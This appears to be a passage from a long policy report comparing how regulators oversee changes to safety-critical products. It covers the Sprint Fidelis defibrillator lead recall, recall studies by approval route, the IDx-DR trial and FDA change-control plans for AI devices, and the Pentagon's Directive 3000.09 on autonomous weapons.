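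According to Maisel, Medtronic began to receive reports of fractured leads within months, but it did not withdraw the product until 15 October 2007, more than three years after launch. Three months earlier, the FDA had approved another change to the lead's design, components or materials through the real-time route, according to beudamed's copy of the agency's record, *P920015 S037*. By the time of the withdrawal, doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the leads worldwide, including 172,000 in the United States, according to an FDA notice. A fracture could cause needless shocks or prevent the ICD from working at all. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Lead* (2007) lists the cause as "Device Design".

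When Medtronic withdrew the lead, an FDA official estimated that fewer than 1% had fractured, but said nobody knew whether the rate would rise, the magazine Patient Care reported. The low figure was partly an effect of the calculation, because many of the leads were new and had had little time to break. Medtronic's *6949 Sprint Fidelis*, a performance page for the main model, gives the share of leads in its registry that survived without failure:

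| Years after implant | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads still working | 98.6% | 93.4% | 88.2% | 76.6% |

Nearly a quarter had failed after ten years, compared with the 3 to 4.5% in families that no maker had recalled.

A clinical trial before approval might still have missed the problem. If researchers had implanted the lead in 300 patients and followed them for a year, about four leads would have failed at the rate in Medtronic's registry, compared with about one of an ordinary design. A difference that small could easily be chance. A trial that followed 1,000 patients for three years would have made the problem unmistakable, with about 66 expected failures instead of about 12. The FDA could have limited sales until such results arrived. Instead, Medtronic and the agency relied on the lead's similarity to earlier ones, but the new lead did not last as long.

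The withdrawal left the leads that had already been implanted in place. An airline can park an aircraft until it has new software, but body tissue grows around a lead, and removing it can injure or kill the patient. Medtronic therefore advised against removing working leads except in unusual cases. One of Maisel's patients received his lead in February 2006. In August 2008, ten months after the withdrawal, it broke as he pulled his shirt over his head. His heart stopped and the ICD gave him many unnecessary shocks, but an ambulance crew saved him. In a 2009 review, *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance*, Medtronic counted 13 deaths possibly or likely linked to fractures, including four connected with removing the lead. In November 2024 it estimated that about 23,900 leads of the main model were still in use in the United States.

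Approval also protected the company in court. In February 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a case about another product, that federal premarket approval bars many state-law suits over a device's safety. A federal court then applied the ruling to patients suing over the Sprint Fidelis. They could not recover damages from the maker on the barred state-law claims, even though the lead had been approved without human testing.

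Supplements do let patients benefit sooner from useful technology, as Rome pointed out in Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*. Two thirds of the supplements in the 2023 study concerned manufacturing, and a clinical trial for each new welding method would delay improvements for little gain. A stricter rule could apply to changes in a part that has to last for years inside the body. *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study* describes a clinical trial of a newer lead design and cites the recalls of the Sprint Fidelis and the Riata, another thin lead that reached the market through a supplement.

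Dubin and colleagues (2023) also found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind. This does not prove that the changes caused the recalls, because doctors may use some devices more heavily, and heavy use could lead to both. The FDA's records rarely show whether a change caused a recall. In 2010, for example, the agency approved a change to the bend relief, a part that protects a tube from kinking, on a heart pump called the HeartMate II. In 2012 the maker recalled the pump because bend reliefs were coming loose, but the database does not state whether the change was responsible. Flight software makers have to keep records that can be used to determine whether a change caused a failure.

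### Which route leads to more recalls

If PMA demands more evidence than 510(k) clearance, devices approved through PMA might be expected to have fewer serious recalls. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered high-risk. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) came through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) came through PMA, and eight were exempt from review. They concluded that the regulatory process needed reform.

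The figures show that many dangerous defects occurred in devices that the FDA had treated as low or moderate risk. To tell whether a 510(k) device is more likely to be recalled, we would also need to know how many devices of each kind are on the market. Dubin and colleagues (2021) counted the devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017 and followed them until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
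|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a high-risk recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

After allowing for time on the market, they found that a PMA device had 2.7 times the risk of any recall and 7.3 times the risk of a high-risk recall. PMA devices include heart valves and defibrillators, whose defects can kill, while many 510(k) devices could do little harm, so these figures don't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. A fair test would compare similar devices that had taken different routes, but few such pairs exist.

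The denominator also depends on what counts as a device. A significant change to a 510(k) product requires a new application, so the changed version counts as another device. Changes to a PMA product stay under the original number, so a lead with 50 supplements counts as one device, and a defect in any version counts against it. Dubin and colleagues counted this way because the FDA does, and it probably makes PMA devices look worse. An earlier study apparently counted supplements as devices, which gave it nearly 6,000 devices instead of 310, and it put the chance of a high-risk recall at 0.45%. Neither study's figure measures how likely a particular model is to fail.

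Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that monitors its products closely may find and correct more defects than one that ignores complaints.

### Adverse-event reports, recalls and registries

Much about a device is still unknown when it is approved, so US law requires makers to report problems. They normally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Like the rules for aircraft, this requirement covers malfunctions that hurt nobody. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors generally report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

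Device makers file many adverse event reports late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) summarises an analysis of 4.4 million reports from makers between September 2019 and December 2022. Makers filed 71% within 30 days of learning of the event, 4.5% between one and six months, and 9.1% later still. The remaining 15% lacked valid dates. BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports evidently includes those without valid dates, so about 600,000 are known to be late. The late reports included 1,004 reports of deaths. Three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that the FDA could make reporting considerably more timely by pressing a few firms.

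Some events never reach the database. Maisel described how prosecutors charged EndoVascular Technologies with failing to report more than 2,600 malfunctions and 12 deaths involving a device for repairing the body's main artery. Health workers also underreport. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. These are rough averages, because results varied widely between surveys.

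Software problems are especially hard to find in the reports. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports for all devices from 2015 to 2019, but only 215 were in product categories for stand-alone medical software. Software inside a defibrillator or an infusion pump falls under that device's category, so the small number does not show that medical software rarely fails.

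Makers start most recalls voluntarily after a defect emerges. A recall can involve correcting a device as well as removing it, and the Sprint Fidelis recall called for doctors to stop implanting the lead and return unused ones. The FDA grades recalls from class I, the most dangerous, to class III, the reverse of its numbering for devices. It can order a recall if a company refuses to act, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, but Maisel argued that leaving the timing to companies creates a conflict of interest, because they lose sales when they recall a device. Airlines face a similar conflict over grounding aircraft, but the FAA routinely issues binding directives.

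A registry can detect problems that voluntary and late reports miss. It enrols patients when they receive a device and follows them, so researchers know how many devices are at risk as well as how many have failed. Medtronic's registry for the main Sprint Fidelis model enrolled 986 leads and recorded 78 fractures. The FDA can also order studies after approval, but it has not always enforced those orders. In 2005 it reported that it could not find 22% of the studies it had required between 1998 and 2000.

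Someone must also have the authority to act on a registry's results. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2007), which runs hospitals for former US service members, had a national surveillance centre for defibrillators. Three days after Medtronic withdrew the Sprint Fidelis, the centre sent the department's doctors guidance on managing patients who already had the lead.

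## AI diagnostic devices and pre-approved change plans

When diagnostic software misses a disease, nobody may find out for years, whereas doctors can usually tell when a defibrillator lead has broken. To learn how often the software errs, someone has to examine the same patients by a more accurate method. In 2017 the company IDx paid for such a trial of IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The software is autonomous, meaning that the clinic gets a result without a clinician interpreting the photographs. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it through De Novo classification, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

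Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that more than 24,000 people in the United States lose their vision each year to diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Treatment works best if it starts early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, the system tested in the trial, lets them have the test at a primary care clinic.

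### The trial of IDx-DR

A clinic employee takes two photographs of each eye. One part of the software checks the pictures and prompts the employee to retake any that are out of focus or show the wrong area. Another part checks for the signs eye doctors look for, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. It has a separate detector for each sign, and another trained program combines the findings. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the doctor then gets one of two results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months.

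Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics. The staff who ran IDx-DR had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers. Because IDx had an interest in the outcome, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final.

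Trials like this report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. The trial plan set goals for both, and IDx had discussed those goals with the FDA. The table covers the 819 patients with complete results.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
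| Patients classified correctly | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

The specificity estimate is slightly above the raw figure of 89.5% because it corrects for the extra high-risk patients the trial recruited. Both estimates are above their goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true value might be below that level. For the formal test, the trial only had to show that sensitivity was above 75%, which it did comfortably.

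An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. The laboratory experts had graded the same flat pictures that the software received, so they could not see disease that the pictures did not show. The Wisconsin readers could see more disease because experienced photographers had taken their pictures with better cameras. A maker that relied on the laboratory figure would have told doctors to expect the software to miss 3 cases in 100 instead of about 13.

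Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less urgent. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading scale. For a patient who would otherwise skip the examination, the software is probably a clear improvement.

### What the authorisation covers

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision, floaters, or previous laser treatment or surgery on the retina. It used only the Topcon NW400 camera and took place only in primary care offices. These limits on patients, equipment and setting make up an operating envelope. The 87% figure does not apply outside that envelope, even if the software still produces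 an answer.

The software enforces part of the envelope by rejecting poor pictures. It gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients whom the Wisconsin readers had graded, and ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic has to treat a missing result as a reason to refer the patient. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, which compared the system with an ophthalmologist's examination, found that sensitivity and specificity both fell when it included patients without a usable picture. Staff have to check the other limits, for instance by asking whether the patient sees floaters.

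A negative result also covers only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR flagged five of them. It was not designed to find glaucoma, but a patient who hears "negative" may well conclude that her eyes are healthy.

### How a change plan works

IDx tested a locked system, and European aviation guidance likewise covers only machine-learning software that no longer changes. But manufacturers keep collecting images and clinics buy new cameras, both of which are reasons to retrain the software. Retraining can alter any of its answers, so a significant update would normally need a new application. According to Innolitics, a later filing for IDx-DR already included a protocol to limit the risk from changes to the algorithm.

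Congress gave pre-approved change plans a legal basis in December 2022. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has approved. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a poor product approved by promising to improve it. The FDA may also require the plan to include performance standards and list whom the maker will notify if the device does not work as intended.

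The law also limits how far small differences can accumulate through 510(k) clearances. A competitor may compare its product only with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what the agency expects. The agency reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the FDA's summary of the new edition describes the same three parts.

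The description of modifications lists the maker's planned changes. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more pictures to reduce false alarms. The maker must say how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the changes, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA is more permissive than Europe's aviation regulator because it is willing to consider plans under which a device updates itself, though it suggests that makers set firm limits on such updates.

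The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. It includes the pass marks, which the maker must set before seeing the test results. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different clinics than the training data. If an update misses a pass mark and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and must not release the update.

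The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For example, an update that adds a camera and another that speeds up the analysis could each be harmless alone, but the faster program might handle the new camera's pictures badly.

A plan may not change the device's intended use or, in general, its indications for use, which state the disease and the patients the device is for. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that examines skin lesions could add new smartphones whose cameras meet a specification in the plan, but would need a new application to use heat-sensing cameras or to offer the software directly to patients. If an armed force adopted the same rule, it could retrain a target-recognition program on more pictures of the same tanks without a new review, but would need one to add trucks to the list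 of targets.

A change can also fall outside a plan because of how the maker carries it out. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard than the one it promised. The company probably needs a new application, however good the results are. If a maker releases a significant change that departs from its plan, the device is generally considered "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek a court injunction or seize the device. Changes to the plan itself also generally need FDA review.

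### An invented example

Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs from one camera. The company and its figures are invented. Its approved plan allows it to retrain the software on new photographs from the same camera, under these rules:

- An outside contractor holds a fixed test set of photographs from 2,000 patients, 500 of whom have the disease. The company may submit one version per update, and the contractor returns only the totals.
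- The new version must do at least as well as the approved one, which detected 440 of the 500 patients with the disease (88%) and cleared 1,350 of the 1,500 without it (90%).
- It must detect at least 80% of cases in each of five subgroups. One consists of patients with cataracts, which cloud the photographs.
- Two weeks before release, every clinic receives the new figures and revised instructions.
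- Each month after release, specialists examine 300 randomly chosen patients whom the software cleared. If more than 15 have the disease, the company restores the previous version within two days.

The company then develops two updates. It retrains one version on 40,000 more photographs from the approved camera. It adapts the other to a cheaper handheld camera and tests it on 40,000 handheld photographs.

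| | Pass mark | More photographs | Handheld camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases detected, of 500 | 440 | 455 | 460 |
| Healthy patients cleared, of 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,365 | 1,380 |
| Cases detected in patients with cataracts, of 80 | 64 | 69 | 70 |
| Change listed in the plan | | yes | no |
| What happens next | | The company releases it | The company applies to the FDA |

The handheld version has the better scores, but it has to go back to the FDA because the agency hasn't considered whether the test suits a handheld camera. Its pictures might have flaws that the old test set didn't include, such as blur from an unsteady hand. The company can release the other version without asking the FDA, as long as it documents the change. If that version had detected only 60 of the 80 patients with cataracts, the company would have had to keep the old one, even though the new one had a better overall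 score.

The limit of one version per update guards against passing by luck. A version that detects only 86% of cases on average would still detect at least 440 of 500 about one time in nine. If the company could submit ten such versions and their results varied independently, at least one would pass about two times in three. The FDA asks makers who reuse a test set how they will keep their developers from learning too much about it.

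The subgroup rule is weaker than it looks because 80 patients is a small sample. A version that detects only 75% of cases in patients with cataracts would pass nearly one time in five. The monthly check partly makes up for this. If a fifth of patients have the disease, the retrained version should miss about 7 cases among 300 patients it clears. If its overall sensitivity fell to 75%, it would miss about 19, and the company would probably have to restore the old version within a month or two.

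### Recalls and missing clinical studies

The FDA last updated its list of AI devices on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New*. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the list, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most reached the market through 510(k) clearance. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised change plans under all the main routes, which are 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval.

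Few of these devices have evidence as strong as IDx-DR's, and even the IDx-DR trial measured accuracy, not whether fewer patients lost their sight. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows in its title how rarely outcomes are tested. The MADIT-RIT trial of defibrillator settings showed why they matter.

Two studies examined whether AI devices with less clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some several times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds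 of a recall.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

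On these raw figures, devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But the difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Hardware made a much larger difference. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their stronger result.

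Missing evidence is therefore a plausible cause of recalls, but neither study establishes that it causes them. A clinical study may also be too weak to prevent a recall. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which used the same 903 devices, found that details of the study design were reported for only four of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study.

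### Whether adverse-event reports can reveal a wrong diagnosis

A low recall rate is reassuring only if somebody would notice the errors. Ren and colleagues searched for the devices in their study in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse-event reports, and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they matched reports by maker and device name and so may have missed some. Even so, makers evidently learned of many faults in other ways.

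*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that critics of AI devices have focused on training data and paid much less attention to the reporting system. The paper says it is unclear how well MAUDE captures the problems particular to AI.

Makers have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a missed diagnosis may not look like any of these. A patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears is told to return in a year. If her sight later worsens, she and her doctor will probably blame the diabetes. The missed diagnosis is not obviously a malfunction either, since the maker disclosed that the software misses about 13% of cases.

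The important change to detect is a rise in the share of missed cases. Suppose clinics screen 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom have the disease. At a sensitivity of 87%, the software misses 260 of them. If new cameras or a different mix of patients reduce sensitivity to 80%, it misses 400. None of the extra 140 cases would look unusual on its own, so someone would have to re-examine a sample of the cleared patients to detect the change. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will track diagnostic errors that do not count as adverse events, but it does not require a particular method.

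### Which software the FDA reviewed in 2026

These rules apply only to software that the law treats as a medical device. Congress has excluded some programs, including wellness apps unrelated to disease and certain tools that advise health professionals. An advisory tool is excluded only if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. IDx-DR could not qualify for this exclusion because it is meant to make a professional's reading of the image unnecessary.

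The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that the FDA had updated its guidance on wellness products and advisory tools, and called the agency's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory". Doctors and patients may get low-risk tools sooner as a result. But software that is not a device is also exempt from the rules on changes and adverse-event reports, so the FDA would have little way of discovering that it had misjudged the risk.

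The FDA had also considered exempting several types of AI radiology software from 510(k) clearance. About 78% of the 1,357 devices in the study of patient outcomes were for radiology, so an exemption could affect much of the market.

The FDA has been more cautious about generative AI, which composes new text or images. By September 2026 it had authorised no devices that use generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. In March it granted breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review, to RecovryAI's app for patients. The FDA later published a discussion paper on regulating such devices. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the paper proposes testing a device's competency with benchmarks, then confirming the results in clinical use. This resembles a doctor's examinations and supervised training more than the inspection of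 a machine. The comment period ended on 19 October.

Makers of internet-connected devices must plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses after sale. Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how well AI devices perform once they are in use.

### Who should judge an update

One argument for change plans is that a locked model does not stay equally accurate when its surroundings change. If every retraining needs a new application, a maker may save up improvements for years while clinics use a version the maker knows is worse. Another is that the FDA examines the pass marks before the maker has any results, whereas in an ordinary application a company can choose the most flattering analysis after seeing the data.

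The objection to change plans is that the maker does most of the judging, since it collects the data, runs the test and decides whether the update has passed. The FDA learns the details mainly through inspections or the next application, and even then it does not intend to review again whether updates made under the plan were adequate. Aircraft makers can also approve some minor changes by a method agreed beforehand, but change plans cover changes that would otherwise need an application. *From Bench to Bedside*, a law article on health care AI, describes the principles for such plans as "by no means settled" and stresses continuous monitoring after approval.

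The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company judges its own work. Boeing's staff relied on an assumption about pilots that the FAA had not tested. Under a change plan, by contrast, the regulator sees the main assumptions and pass marks in advance. A sensitivity of 88% on a fixed test set is also less open to interpretation than a judgment about how pilots will react. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues compared devices with and without change plans, so their studies cannot show whether the plans have made devices safer.

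Change plans seem justified for narrow updates whose success a fixed test can measure. Their main weakness is that the maker can run that test without independent review. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to keep test data away from their developers, but it does not ask them to have an outside body hold the data. IDx gave an outside contractor control of its software and results for the 2017 trial, and the FDA could require makers to do the same for each significant update.

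## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense buys and uses the autonomous weapons it approves, unlike the FDA, which neither sells nor uses the software it approves. The department sets out its approval rules in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires much more than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must approve certain weapons twice, supported by tests and legal reviews, and may have to repeat the process if a weapon changes substantially.

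Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over an area for up to 30 minutes, uses a camera and a neural network to find trucks carrying enemy air-defence radars, and dives on the first one it recognises. The directive would apply to this drone at nearly every step.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sees three radar trucks on her screen and sends it to attack them, but autonomous if she sends it to look for any truck of that model.

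The difference matters because semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Their software may find and identify possible targets, rank them and choose when to fire, as long as the operator selects the targets. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision. A weapon would still count as semi-autonomous if its operator accepted a recommendation every few seconds, although American officials argued in 2018 that pressing a button reflexively involves hardly any judgment.

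The Pentagon has added to the confusion by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive has no such rule, and it defines weapons that attack without further human action and provides a procedure for approving them.

### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer. For smaller programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, when the engineers already have a design to defend.

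The weapon needs a second approval before fielding. Two of the three officials are the same as before, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. A working group with members from the testing, legal, AI and other offices supports them. Fielding means any operational use, including use of prototypes, however the department acquired the weapon. The Army would still need this approval to send 200 drones to a war if it called them prototypes.

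| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within limits | Not listed |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | Not listed |
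| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures exist, with monitoring |
| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that programmers can correct it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The directive's sequence of reviews resembles the FAA's, in which reviewers look at plans first and evidence later. But the list of what to review before fielding omits limits on time and area and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Elsewhere, the directive requires tests, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon keeps to its limits, so careful officials would check this anyway. The list should still include that check, because a finished weapon may exceed the limits in its design.

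### Limits on time and area

An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version of the directive limited only the period.

Suppose a commander limits the drone to 30 minutes and a square ten kilometres on each side. If the drone is following a truck when it reaches the edge of the square, it must break off or request permission to continue. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it must break off. The weapon enforces this part of its operating envelope itself, as IDx-DR does when it rejects a blurred photograph, so nobody has to track the time.

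But the directive sets no maximum time or area. The square could be 200 kilometres wide and the search could last for days, provided the commander intended it. Time and area also affect the danger only indirectly. Suppose the drone's network mistakes one ordinary truck in 10,000 for a radar truck, and each error is independent. With the same drone, time limit and size of square, the chance of a mistaken attack is about one in 200 if the drone sees 50 ordinary trucks in a remote valley, and about one in four if it sees 3,000 along a motorway.

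A useful limit for this weapon would therefore include the amount of civilian traffic. The directive allows for this by including "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", but it leaves the choice to the people responsible for each weapon. Civilian traffic is also harder to measure than crosswind, because a commander may have only yesterday's pictures of the road.

### Tests and legal review

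Section 3 of the directive requires two kinds of testing, regardless of how the department buys the weapon. In developmental testing, engineers check the weapon while they are building it. In operational testing, troops use it under realistic conditions. Both must consider an enemy who adapts, for example by covering radar trucks with netting or parking decoys beside a hospital. This requirement goes beyond DO-178C, because an automatic landing system has to handle fog but not an enemy trying to defeat it. Testers must also attack the weapon's computers and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

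The directive sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements. It requires developers to reduce them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explains that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. That is reasonable, and the FDA also weighs benefits against risks. But IDx discussed numerical goals with the FDA before its trial. If nobody sets a number for the drone before it is tested, officials can look at the results and accept whatever error rate they find.

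The directive does require the under secretary for research to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Testers could check whether the drone met such a threshold. To be 95% confident that the network misidentifies no more than one ordinary truck in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent examples without an error. They could not fly the drone over that many trucks, but they could collect that many pictures. They would then have to show that the pictures resembled the place where the Army planned to fight.

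The directive requires the department to collect data after the initial operational tests and to test further changes to ensure that they "have not degraded" critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states. The drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning, and a table called the state transition matrix records which states can follow each one. If an update let the drone go from searching to attacking without tracking the truck first, testers might have to repeat operational tests on the whole system.

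This works well for conventional software, but retraining the neural network could change which trucks the drone attacks without adding a state or a transition. Code coverage has the same weakness for neural networks. Testers would have to find the change by running the old and new versions on the same pictures.

Lawyers must review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and every modification of one, even those that need no senior review. They check whether each one complies with American and international law, especially the law of war. For the drone, they would need to know how well it distinguishes radar trucks from civilian ones, so the quality of their review depends on the tests. Even a thorough review cannot settle whether a particular strike will be proportionate, because the lawyers do not know who will be near the truck.

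### When a changed weapon needs a new review

A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval, both before development and before fielding, if any of five things "substantially differ" from what officials approved.

| What differs | Possible change to the drone |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Engineers replace the neural network with a different design |
| Missions | The drone patrols a border instead of clearing a route for aircraft |
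| Environments | Engineers adapt it from desert to city |
| Targets | It attacks rocket launchers as well as radar trucks |
| Enemy countermeasures | The Army expects decoys that earlier tests did not include |

This list suits learned software better than a rule about lines of code would, because it covers the surroundings and the enemy. But the clause refers to "modified versions" and variants, so it is unclear whether the Army needs a new senior review to move an unchanged drone from the desert to a city. Another clause requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval. If the approval covered only deserts, that should prevent the move, provided the commander knows what the approval covered.

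The directive also does not name anyone to decide whether a difference is substantial. The military services submit weapons that require approval, so the service that wants the change normally makes the first judgment. It can ask the working group for advice but does not have to. Boeing similarly judged its own change when it extended MCAS to low speeds and saw no need to revise the safety assessment. An Army programme manager with a deadline might likewise decide that a new network is not a substantial change.

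The number of later changes that an approval covers depends largely on how officials word it. If they approve the drone for "military vehicles in open country", the approval will cover dozens of later changes, but it will cover few if they name the truck models, the terrain and the version of the network. The FDA prefers narrow lists because they cover fewer later changes.

The directive also requires weapons that programmers can correct rapidly. If the drone starts to mistake ambulances for radar trucks, troops need new software within days. But if the correction substantially changes the algorithm, it needs two more senior reviews. The directive has no equivalent of the predetermined change control plan that the FDA accepts for AI medical devices.

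### Monitoring a weapon in service

Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its data and its use. The military services must also watch for changes that call for new tests. Such monitoring could help with the drone, since its network might classify a new model of civilian truck as a radar truck.

Monitoring for such changes is only part of incident feedback. The directive does not require a unit whose drone hits a school bus to tell the three officials who approved the drone, or explain how they would withdraw their approval. Other military rules provide for accident investigations, and the defense secretary can order any weapon out of use. But the directive, unlike the rules for aircraft makers, does not list failures that must be reported or set a deadline for reporting them.

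### What the testing manual adds

In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which explains how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one, tune it with another, and share a third with the testers so both can measure the same things. The fourth, the independent test set, contains no examples from the other three, and developers never see it.

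The independent set must represent the conditions of use and include examples unlike the training data. For the drone, it might include dust, damaged trucks and a type of camouflage that the developers had not considered. It should also grow over time. Having an independent set answers one of the main objections to change plans for medical devices, which is that the FDA asks companies to withhold test data from their developers but lets the companies hold the data themselves. However, the manual allows the set to be entirely synthetic. This could be a problem because, in the FAA study of the runway network, simulated pictures from one airport provided no evidence about real cameras.

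The manual notes that training the same model twice on the same data can produce different results, and that compressing a model to fit a weapon's computer can change how the model behaves. It also requires tests of people and machine together, including response times and measurements of operators' mental and physical condition. Such tests might have shown that Boeing was wrong to assume pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds.

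The directive requires testing to extend into operations and testers to examine unexpected behaviour as a system "learns and changes". It therefore allows for weapons that learn in service, whereas EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that no longer change. A weapon that learns in service could become different from the one officials approved, even if nobody decided to modify it.

The manual reasonably excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning, because procedures for testing them were not mature at the time. In 2026, the White House ordered the national security agencies to make the most advanced AI models widely available without delay. The AI that the Pentagon is adopting fastest may therefore be the kind that its test manual does not cover.

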